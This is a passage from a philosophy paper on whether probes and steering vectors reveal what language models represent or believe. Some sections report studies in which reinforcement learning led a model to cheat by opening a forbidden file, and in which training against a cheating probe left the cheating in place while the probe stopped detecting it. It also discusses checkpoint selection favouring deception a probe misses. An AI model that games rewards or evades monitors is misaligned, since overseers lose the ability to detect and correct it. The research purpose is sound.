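A defender of steering could reply that these problems affect every method, and that intervention is still the best evidence of use we have. Neuroscientists rely on it for the same purpose. Under Parker and Newsome's criteria, as Baker and colleagues describe them, neural activity is a perceptual representation only if manipulating it changes the subject's judgments and preventing it impairs the subject's perception. For example, interventions on a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain influence the animal's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. Damage to the fusiform face area impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

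The reply is largely right. Teleosemanticists need this kind of evidence too, because a layer can't be a consumer of a signal to which it is unable to respond. An intervention can therefore help to show that the model contains a consumer, even though the vector isn't one. But Parker and Newsome also ask what happens when the activity is missing, and adding a vector doesn't test that. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, and warn that it may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. An intervention is more informative when it meets the following conditions:

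- The change stays within the natural range. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were far too long to meet this condition. It isn't enough to check the range along the vector, either. The patch in the small network used a value from a real input, but no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs. The whole altered activation should resemble activations that the model produces by itself.
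- Adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects. If both make a model refuse fewer requests, the vector may just be disrupting the computation.
- The effect is specific. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If steering changes refusal by 0.6 and two controls by 0.1 each, the result is 0.75. If it changes all three by 0.6, the result is 0.33. The measure is only as good as the choice of controls.
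- Random vectors of the same length have much less effect. If the researcher found her vector by an automatic search, she should also run the search on a layer with random weights, since Makelov and colleagues' search succeeded there.
- Ablation points to the same conclusion. If removing the variation along a direction changes nothing, the direction may be dormant.

Ablation can also mislead. In the small network, deleting the component along the illusory direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which changes the output from 1 to 0, but setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output at 1. Removing a whole part of the model, as well as a single direction within it, is therefore a safer test. Other parts of a model also sometimes compensate when a researcher disables one, so an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model never used the part.

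The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 shows what a careful intervention can achieve. Makelov and colleagues found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to this direction. They also compared it with the direction that most affects how the main later heads choose between the two names. The cosine similarity was 0.78, where identical directions would score 1 and random ones typically about 0.03. The heads in layers 7 and 8 are therefore a plausible producer of the signal and the later heads a plausible consumer, although only evidence about training could show that they have those functions.

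It is less clear whether the signal is descriptive, meaning that the repeated name came first, or directive, meaning that the later heads should avoid the first name. Patching along the direction in GPT-2 would have the same effect on either reading. Baker and colleagues note a similar gap in research on frogs, where experiments identified the neural states that guide prey capture without determining what those states represent.

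## Cases in which a probe or a vector becomes part of the system

An ordinary probe is not a consumer, because researchers fit it after training and don't pass its output to the model. A classifier needs a separate assessment if researchers train it along with the model or use it to decide which of the model's answers users see. That assessment depends on whether the added part helped shape the activations, whether its output affects what the system does, and when it started to do either.

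### A classifier trained together with the model

Harding describes a common way of adapting BERT to a new task. In pre-training, BERT learned to predict hidden words and whether one sentence followed another in the original text. To make it classify sentences by grammaticality, developers attach a linear classifier that takes the last layer's activation at the first token as input and outputs the probability that the sentence is grammatical. They then train BERT and the classifier together on labelled sentences.

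If the developers froze BERT and trained only the classifier, the classifier would be a linear probe. But when they train both together, the gradient passes through the classifier into BERT's layers, so the layers and the classifier adapt to each other. The classifier's output is also the whole system's output. The classifier is therefore a consumer of the activation it reads, on any theory that allows gradient descent to create functions.

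The classifier at the end consumes only a signal about grammar. In Harding's example, the tuned BERT model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the consumer of that representation must be somewhere in the layers that computed the answer. We can't learn from the final classifier what those layers represented about "waltzes".

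### Probes that take part in training

Researchers have recently begun to use probes to train unwanted behaviour out of models. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which a probe's score can change a model. Suppose the model writes a text τ with probability π(τ), a probe gives the activations for that text a score s, and training should lower the average score. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

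average of [s · ∇log π(τ)] + average of [∇s],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The term containing π makes high-scoring texts less likely. The term ∇s lowers the score of a given text by changing its activations. Researchers who want to use the score only as a reward leave out ∇s.

The toy probe from earlier, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4, gave the activation (3, 1) a score of 2. Suppose this probe detects cheating, and (3, 1) is the activation for a text in which the model cheats. A reward that penalizes the score makes the model less likely to write that text. Sending the gradient through the activation also pushes the activation in the direction opposite to w. A step of size 0.5 would move it to (2, 1), which scores 0, even though the model still cheats in the same text.

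Fel and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3.5-9B, which had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether or not gradients passed through the activations. The probe's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts fell from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%) when gradients passed through the activations, but stayed between 87% and 90% when they did not. A newly fitted linear probe scored 97% or 98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information, but the original probe no longer detected it reliably.

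When a model is trained with gradients from a probe that detects cheating, the probe helps explain why the activations have their present form, much as bats that hunt túngara frogs by their calls help explain the form of those calls. This training changes the activations so that the probe responds less, but it doesn't give any part of the model the function of helping the probe detect cheating. Millikan's theory requires the producer to cooperate with the consumer, so on that theory the probe is still not a consumer.

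If training rewarded the model for making the label easier for a probe to read from its activations, the activations would have their form partly because they let the probe succeed, as with BERT's classifier. If the developers then removed the probe, the activations could still have the function of informing it, just as a beaver's splash means danger even when no other beaver is close enough to hear it.

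When a probe's score serves only as a reward, it influences the model as a human rater does, by affecting which texts the model learns to write. The separation between probe and model is even clearer in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors, with rewards that came partly from probes. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. During training, the reward probes never read the trained model's own activations, so they can't have been consumers of them.

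Training can also remove a consumer of information without removing the information. Fel and colleagues trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell land birds from water birds using photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. With ordinary training, the model was right 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. They then penalised the final classifier for sensitivity to the direction that separates the two backgrounds, which raised worst-combination accuracy to at least 93%. With some versions of the penalty, the original background probe still worked almost perfectly, even though the classifier had largely stopped using the background information.

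### Probes that check a deployed model

Prasad and colleagues also ran probes while the model was answering questions. One probe marks the phrases that make factual claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When the estimate is high enough, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The system then inserts any correction into the answer, and the model continues from the amended text. This reduced false claims by roughly 31% even with the original, untrained version of Gemma.

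These probes affect what the system does, but they didn't influence Gemma's weights. Similarly, a smoke alarm can shut off a furnace, but the furnace doesn't produce smoke in order to inform the alarm. On Millikan's theory, the activation is still only a natural sign for the probe.

Shea's 2018 theory may give a different answer, because it doesn't require a cooperative producer. If the system consists of Gemma, the probes and the correction procedure, the correlation between Gemma's activations and false claims helps explain the system's success, as the theory requires. Baker and colleagues note that a cognitive system could even include parts of the environment, so there is no obvious reason to exclude a probe. We could then say that the combined system represents a claim as doubtful, but it wouldn't follow that Gemma does so without the probes.

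### Choosing between checkpoints

Developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and release one of them. Suppose a developer saves 16, runs a deception probe on each, and releases the one with the lowest score. The probe then helps explain why this set of weights is in use, although no gradient passed through the probe.

She is selecting among whole models, but a single round of selection explains only which model she released, not why that model produces its activations as it does. Similarly, a basketball team's recruitment policy explains why the team is tall but not why any player grew tall.

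If she continues training from the chosen checkpoint and repeats the process many times, small differences could accumulate, as they do when people breed animals. The probe would then be part of the reason the model has the activations it does. This would be slow, because each choice among 16 checkpoints supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, whereas gradient descent can adjust billions of weights in a single step.

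What the developer selects for also matters. If she wants low deception scores, she may favour checkpoints whose deception the probe misses, which again makes the probe more like a bat than a female frog. If she instead plans to use the probe as a monitor after release, she may choose the checkpoints on which it is most accurate. After enough rounds of this selection, the model's activations would be the way they are partly because they inform the probe, and it would be hard to deny that the probe was a consumer.

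Using probes to choose among a model's answers doesn't change the model's weights. Prasad and colleagues, for example, used probes to pick the best of 32 proposed corrections.

### A steering vector present during fine-tuning

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed preventative steering, a way to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data. During fine-tuning, they added a steering vector that induces the trait, then removed it afterwards.

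A simple case shows why adding a vector during training might keep a model from learning a trait. Suppose the trait's strength in the output is m + s, where m comes from the model's weights and s from the vector. The trait has strength 2 in the training texts, and m starts at 0. With the loss ½(m + s − 2)², gradient descent changes m in proportion to 2 − m − s. Without the vector, m rises to 2. If s is 2, there is no error to correct, so m stays at 0 and the trait is absent once the vector is removed. If s is 3, m falls to −1, leaving the model with less of the trait than it started with.

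Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found a similar reversal when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers. Ordinary training pushed the activations further along the trait direction, while training with the vector pushed them back. On a scale from 0 to 100, another language model rated the evil in the tuned model's answers at 91.9 without the vector and 37.5 with it. A random vector of the same length gave hardly any protection. Removing the part of the gradient along the trait direction weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so that part isn't the whole explanation.

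The effects also extend beyond the trait the vector is named for. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on data that encourages hallucination. At the highest strength they tried, the vector reduced the model's hallucination score to 77.3%. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell much further, from 72.3% to 4.4%.

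The vector in these experiments helped shape the weights, but like any steering vector it can't respond to a representation, so influencing training isn't enough to make a part a consumer. The vector is more like a feature of the environment in which the new weights succeeded. On Millikan's theory it may even be a Normal condition for them, since an explanation of how they lowered the loss would have to mention it. If so, developers who remove the vector are deliberately running the new weights outside their Normal conditions. This would apply only to the small matrices that Grant and colleagues added and trained, because the original weights got their functions from earlier training.

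Permanently adding a probe or vector to the network is also not enough to make it part of the system. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with steering built into their weights. Further training could restore the earlier behaviour while leaving the edit intact, apparently by routing the computation around it.

### Models that report an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used steering vectors to test whether models can report on their own internal states. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust". A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the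 word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected vector on 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. It detected random vectors on only 9 of 100 trials, and those vectors had to be much longer. Models with only pre-training reported injected vectors no more often than they gave false alarms.

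Noticing an injection and identifying its content seem to be separate abilities. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random injections, with no false alarms. But it named the right concept on only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the researchers steered it without asking about injected thoughts.

In these experiments, the vector stands in for a producer, and the later layers are the candidate consumers. The later layers respond to the injection, but that doesn't show that responding to injections is their function. Lindsey points out that models don't encounter injected vectors in training or ordinary use. The reports may be a by-product of something training did favour, such as a mechanism for detecting when an activation doesn't fit its context. Lindsey doesn't settle on a mechanism and warns that it could be quite shallow.

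*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes small models trained to report injections. If that training works as intended, the later layers acquire the function of responding to injected vectors, and the signal they consume means something like "a vector has been injected". It is less clear whether the reports show more than a tendency to say "yes". As a control, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Across layers and injection strengths, its leaning towards "yes" on this question had a correlation of 0.999 with its leaning on the detection question. They argue that there was no general bias because the average leaning on the control question was close to zero. But a bias that varied with layer and strength could produce the same correlation.

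### Brain-computer interfaces and reading

A brain-computer interface can turn a probe into a consumer in stages. Engineers record activity from the motor cortex of a paralysed person who is trying to move, and fit a decoder, often a linear one, to predict the intended movement. At this stage the decoder is just a probe. The engineers then let it control a cursor that the person can see, so its output affects what happens, as with Gemma's fact-checking probes. The person's control improves with practice, and the recorded neurons can change how they fire to suit the decoder, even if the engineers leave it unchanged. The neurons then fire as they do partly because firing that way led the decoder to move the cursor to the right place.

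The decoder is now a consumer on Millikan's theory, although it is man-made, outside the skull and often linear. A language model with frozen weights never reaches this last stage because its weights don't change in response to a probe, however long the probe controls its output.

Learning to read gives existing brain tissue a new function. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so the brain is very unlikely to have evolved an area for it. When people learn to read, a region of the visual cortex that would otherwise respond mainly to things such as objects and faces starts responding strongly to written words. Language areas then use its output to recognise the words. Although the region evolved to process visual shapes, it now signals words because the person learned to read.

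These cases suggest that a part of a system is a consumer of a representation if it responds to that representation, its responses contribute to what the system does, and the past success of those responses helps explain why the producer makes the representation as it does. It doesn't matter whether the part is linear, external, or built by someone.

### How soon a new function counts

Theorists disagree about when a new part satisfies the historical requirement. BERT is pretrained with a classifier that uses the first token's activation to predict whether one sentence follows another. To adapt BERT to judge grammar, developers replace that classifier with a new one that uses the same activation but starts with random weights. At first the new classifier has not shaped that activation, but after a few thousand training updates it clearly has.

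On Cummins's view, the classifier has a function as soon as it contributes to what the system does. On Shea's view, feedback must first have stabilised the outcome, which could happen within a single training run. Garson's looser definition might also allow the classifier to gain a function that quickly. On a strict reading of Neander's definition, no amount of fine-tuning would give it one. Millikan could say that the classifier has a derived function from the start, but that wouldn't give BERT's activations any content of their own.

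Claims about very short fine-tuning runs are hard to settle because nobody has proposed a minimum number of updates, and there may be no exact boundary. It is similarly unclear when an old function is lost. Once BERT's original classifier is gone, a theorist who counts only recent history would say that the first-token activation gradually loses the function of signalling whether two sentences belong together. A theorist who counts the whole history could say that it still has this function, even though nothing consumes the signal any more.

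## What other theories of content say about decodable information

Many philosophers reject teleosemantics, and some rival theories of representation require no consumer. If one of these is right, a successful probe could be strong evidence that a model represents something, even though the probe is not a consumer.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues give use a different part in each of their three levels of representation.

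At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A person's heart rate, for example, represents how excited she is.

At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that a later process could use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but a simple decoder can't extract it until later visual areas have reformatted it. Conversely, a rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls in an easily accessible format, even though the rat only needs to find the food.

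At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its neurons may carry information about the direction of particular dots. Only the neurons that influence its decision count as representations at this level.

Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as a standard Level 2 method, because choosing a linear classifier involves an assumption about which formats are usable. Suppose an activation has two entries, each either +1 or −1, and a property holds exactly when they match. The activation determines whether the property holds, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If a later layer adds a third entry equal to the product of the first two, a linear probe can classify all four. The third entry adds no information but makes the existing information easier to use. A linear probe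 may therefore score poorly simply because the information is in another format.

Baker and colleagues don't think Level 3 is more correct than the other levels, because different levels suit different kinds of research. A developer who wants to adapt a model to a new task only needs to know whether the model contains the right information in a usable format. Level 3 can also exclude states that matter for learning. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anybody, but it may help her learn the language later.

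At a neuroscience conference in 2024, visitors to a poster answered a poll about the level at which they thought about representation and the level at which they published. Some published at a lower level than they thought, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers have a stricter idea of representation than their experiments can test.

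This pluralism is reasonable as long as researchers say which level they mean. But it doesn't extend easily to belief. Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three levels without having beliefs or a mind.

### Informational theories

If carrying information about something is all it takes to represent it, a successful probe is almost enough to show that a model represents what the probe decodes. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, on this view, language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

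Dretske held that a state carries information about a condition only if it guarantees that condition, while a weaker definition requires only that the state make the condition more probable. Suppose an activation pattern occurs with 45 of 50 true statements and 5 of 50 false ones. The pattern raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.5 to 0.9, which satisfies the weaker definition but not Dretske's.

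The weaker definition faces a probabilistic version of the disjunction problem. It seems to allow for error, since the pattern occurs with five false statements. But suppose the 50 statements that produce the pattern are also the only familiar ones. The pattern then raises the probability that a statement is familiar from 0.5 to 1. If the strongest correlation determines the content, the pattern means "this is familiar", and the five apparent errors are not errors.

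Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the wrong side of things. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where they are, but it carries as much information about their locations as it would without the glasses. The amount of information therefore can't explain the error.

Dretske's solution in 1981 was to identify a state's content with the information it carried when the subject finished learning to use it. Later occurrences of the state could then be false. For a language model, the learning period would presumably be its training, so the content of its states would again depend on its history.

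Fodor tried to explain content without relying on history. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras produce that thought too. Zebras would still produce it if painted mules didn't, so the thought means "zebra". To apply this test to a truth probe, a researcher would have to know whether the activation responds to familiarity only because it responds to truth, or the reverse, and she can't learn that from the probe's accuracy.

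### Structural correspondence

Some theorists think that an internal representation resembles a map. Distances between dots on a map preserve the pattern of distances between towns, and a set of activations might preserve a pattern of relations in the world in the same way. A probe that sorts statements into true and false finds very little structure of this kind, while a probe for a quantity finds more. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models, which were trained only on text.

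Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural correspondence is not enough for representation because such correspondences are too easy to find. For example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and there may be some way to match their shades to relations among objects in a person's surroundings. The shades still don't represent those relations, because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

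There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models name capital cities, and found that certain layers add a vector that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing China, the answer tended to become "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This vector came from the model's own computation, so it is better evidence of how the model works than a steering vector from another source.

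It is harder to show that success depends on the activations matching the world, because they might instead match statistics about words. Williams suggests testing cases in which the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could edit the activations to fit the real capitals better, then edit them to fit the word statistics better, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

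Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two language models, then pushed the activations for city names away from the correct coordinates. The models became worse at naming each city's country. But Chen and colleagues did not make the comparison with word statistics, and they counted correct answers as successes. Williams objects that these models had been trained only to predict text, so their success should depend on whether they predict likely text. For example, if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it, "Warsaw" would still be a good prediction even though the answer was false.

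A structural theory therefore needs a standard of success. Williams follows Shea in taking one from the model's training, although other philosophers have proposed different standards. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that several sets of things could have the same structure, and without some such addition nothing would determine which of them the model represents. For example, an ordered series of activations could match years, prices or house numbers equally well.

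### Causal roles without history

Causal-role accounts still require that a representation be used but, like Cummins's definition of function, don't require it to have a particular history. Level 3 is similar, since Baker and colleagues say that researchers working at this level only sometimes ask about selection.

On these accounts, an accurate probe may show that a model represents the decoded information, but only when combined with a successful intervention. In the Othello experiments, for example, editing the activations that the probes had identified changed the model's moves to suit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Fodor's stricter requirement that a representation must affect behaviour in ways that make sense as reasoning. They cite the Othello model's ability to predict permissible moves even for boards that no legal game could produce.

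This approach suits researchers who can examine a finished model but know little about its training. It also avoids the implausible conclusion that an accidental duplicate of a trained network represents nothing.

The main difficulty for a causal-role theory is deciding what a state represents and when it is wrong. Baker and colleagues compare a stroke that disrupts a frog's hunting with artificial stimulation that makes the frog hallucinate a worm. Both affect the frog's behaviour, but only the hallucination does so through its content. They suggest that a state misrepresents when it leads to behaviour that would have suited a different situation, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air as though an object were there. But whether behaviour suits a situation depends on the system's task, and a causal-role theorist can choose between tasks. If a model still answers "Warsaw" after Poland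 moves its capital, the answer is a mistake if the model's task is to answer questions, but not if its task is to predict text. Teleosemanticists try to settle which task counts by looking at what the model's training rewarded.

Baker and colleagues' account also seems to count a researcher with a probe as a user of the model's activations, which teleosemantics does not allow. They define the user of a representation as any process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task in question. The user can be outside the system. For example, a bird that pretends to be injured to lead a predator away from its young uses the predator's representation of injured prey.

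But under this definition, use is relative to a task, and Baker and colleagues note that the content can change with the user. An authentication system could identify people by their recorded brain activity regardless of what that activity represents in the brain. Likewise, a researcher who uses an activation to estimate whether a statement is true gives the activation a meaning for her task, not for the model.

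### Interpretivism

On interpretivist theories, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has a belief if attributing that belief is part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour. The system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to achieve the goals. No particular activation has to carry a belief, so what a probe finds is not directly relevant to whether the model has one.

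Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, while a probe classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. Interpretivists wouldn't conclude from this alone that the model was lying. They would want to know, for example, whether it sends people to Canberra when asked to arrange a visit to the Australian parliament.

David Lewis proposed a version of this project in which the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person, including what happens inside him. Chalmers extends the idea to AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The interpreter of an AI system could use its weights, activations and training history as well as its behaviour, so probe results could be part of the evidence.

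Interpretivism is difficult to apply to language models mainly because a small change in the wording of a question can change their behaviour considerably. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the claim that the models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers, some of which would then be lies. The second reply is risky because an interpreter who can dismiss any inconvenient answer as a lie can make almost any set of beliefs fit the model's behaviour.

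### Combining information and use

Chalmers observes that most theories of content rely on information, on use, or on both. Information seems to work well for perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts, but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has. Many theorists therefore combine the two. In Chalmers's own theory, something like information is central to perception, and inference is central to the rest of thought.

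Probing mainly tests whether a model contains information, whereas causal tracing mainly tests whether the model uses it. For example, researchers corrupt the part of the input that names the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer outputs that the tower is in Paris. They then restore the original activations at different layers to see which layers bring the answer back. Editing the model at such a layer can make it output that the tower is in Rome and that tourists should fly there. But Chalmers notes that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than one sentence, but apparently didn't give the model a general belief about where the tower is.

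Requiring both information and use would leave only h₁ in the earlier toy network, because h₂ had no effect on the output and h₃ carried no information.

### What depends on teleosemantics

The table shows, for each theory, which entries could represent the truth of a statement. The last column covers a network that has the same weights by accident. The bottom row assumes that training can create functions.

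| Theory | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ in the accidental network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational, using present correlations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal-role | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Information and use combined | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the correlation must hold during training |
| Teleosemantic | Yes | No | No | No |

Structural theories have little structure to base content on in this network, because no entry takes more than two values. Interpretivist theories do not assign contents to single entries.

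Attaching a probe to h₂ would change nothing in the table. On the informational theory, h₂ already represented truth before anyone trained the probe. On the other theories in the table, it still doesn't represent truth afterwards, because the network still makes no use of it. The claim that an external classifier's use of information is not the model's own therefore doesn't depend on teleosemantics, although it matters less to someone who thinks representation requires no use.

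Teleosemantics also requires that a state's use helped to shape it. Without this requirement, it does not matter that researchers train a probe after the model has been trained. A causal-role theorist can therefore count the probes that help Gemma correct its answers as users of its activations, although they are not consumers on Millikan's theory.

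## What probe results can show about a model's beliefs

A successful probe is evidence about a model even though the probe is not a consumer. Harding explains how researchers can build on this evidence. She proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
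- Misrepresentation: an activation could get the property wrong.

She takes the criteria from existing philosophy and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete theory. Her own contribution is a way to test each criterion with probes.

### How much information a probe finds

Let Z be the property of interest, such as whether a statement is true. The entropy H(Z) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about Z before we see the activation. If half of the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has made the best possible use of the activation h. The difference is the mutual information between them:

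I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for an activation with thousands of entries, but a probe puts a limit on it. Let the probe's loss on a statement be −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. No probe can have an expected loss below H(Z|h), since no probe can do better than the best possible use of h. Therefore

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss.

Suppose a probe always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9, and that label is correct 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about truth. A second probe has the same accuracy but always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99. Each mistake adds much more to the loss, so the average rises to 0.68 bits and the guaranteed information falls to 0.32 bits. The activations still carry the same information, and the second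 probe only gives a weaker lower bound on it.

A probe with a loss of 1 bit doesn't show whether the information is present, because the information may be in a format that a linear probe can't use.

### Removing and correcting information

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes an "ablate" intervention. This edit to the activation must make probes for the property less certain and leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the way we would expect, the model uses the information.

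Suppose a model is continuing "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit that removes information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the edit has changed the tense but not the model's preference for a singular verb. In a similar test for truth, the edit should bring the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false" closer together, while the model continues to write normal sentences about the same subject.

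The condition about other properties is the hardest to meet, because an activation carries information about far more properties than anyone can check. Harding suggests that researchers list the other properties that might explain the output, train a probe for each, and compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Amnesic probing doesn't guarantee that its deletions leave other properties intact. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

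To test for misrepresentation, researchers apply a "correct" intervention to the model's mistakes. They edit the activation so that the probes give the right label, again leaving other properties alone, and check whether the output improves. For the BERT model that rejected "John danced waltzes across the room", they would edit the activation until probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then became more confident that the sentence was grammatical, that would be evidence that it had misrepresented the word as a verb.

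Copying in the activation from another sentence is easier, but Harding points out that this method assumes the model represented the other sentence correctly, when part of the researcher's aim is to find out whether it represents such things correctly.

### Why a proxy for a consumer is not a consumer

These tests need probes because researchers can't directly see how the later layers decode an activation. They know every multiplication those layers perform, but not which properties of the input the multiplications respond to. Harding therefore treats probes as proxies for the ways the later layers might decode the information.

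Harding provisionally suggests that an accurate probe is a plausible proxy for the model's later layers only if it is linear and no larger than it needs to be. The probe should be linear because there is some evidence that later layers read activations linearly. Her tests then require an edit to work for all the plausible proxies, since any single probe might rely on a trace of the information that the model doesn't use. Researchers would train several probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible proxies. They can also blank out random parts of the activation while training a probe, which makes the probe more likely to pick up every copy of the information.

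A probe can serve as a proxy for a model's later layers, but it is not itself a consumer of the model's representations. It is informative to the extent that the later layers respond to the activation much as it does. If they do, those layers are the candidate consumers, and they would be even if nobody had trained the probe. If they respond differently, the probe is a poor proxy, and the model may not contain a consumer of the information the probe extracts.

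Harding's tests show whether a model uses information for a task the researcher has specified. Like other tests on a finished model, they can't show that this use is a function. Harding intends her criteria to suit theories that emphasise the producer as well as those that emphasise the consumer, so she leaves each theory to add its own requirements.

### Standards for belief

Harding asks what parts of a model represent, not what the model as a whole believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on it. For example, economists can learn about a person's beliefs by offering bets, but this doesn't work well on a language model because it can't collect winnings.

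| Standard | Requirement | Can a probe test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | Yes, on settled facts |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs fit together logically and do not change when a sentence is rephrased | Yes, even when nobody knows the answers |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for different subjects | Yes, by training on one subject and testing on another |
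| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | No, this takes an intervention |

All four are matters of degree. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can measure it only on settled, unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most scientists.

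Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the correct answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is also too weak by itself, because a representation of what is true in some imaginary world would satisfy it.

Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. A lack of uniformity is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a probe on new subjects than to deny that the model believes anything.

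In one thought experiment, a model has to choose something to take out in the rain, and it normally recommends an umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a vector that merely promotes the word "false" would change that answer too.

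No test covers every way a model might use a belief, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on other things, such as the model's aims. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different answers.

A representation can meet the three standards that a probe can test without meeting the fourth. For example, h₂ in the earlier toy network could meet all three, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

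Belief also differs from other attitudes a system might take to the same proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents people from a certain group being denied loans, which it might believe happens often or might have as a goal. He also distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from active judgments. In a neural network, a standing belief would be encoded in the weights, so a probe on the activations can at most find a judgment the model is making at the time.

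### Truth probes and negation

The first truth probes for language models met only the standard of accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their datasets contained no negated statements. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

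Burns and colleagues tried to avoid relying on labelled facts by looking for a probe whose answers were coherent. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, this method also proved fragile when the sentences contained negations, apparently because too many things other than belief are coherent in the required way.

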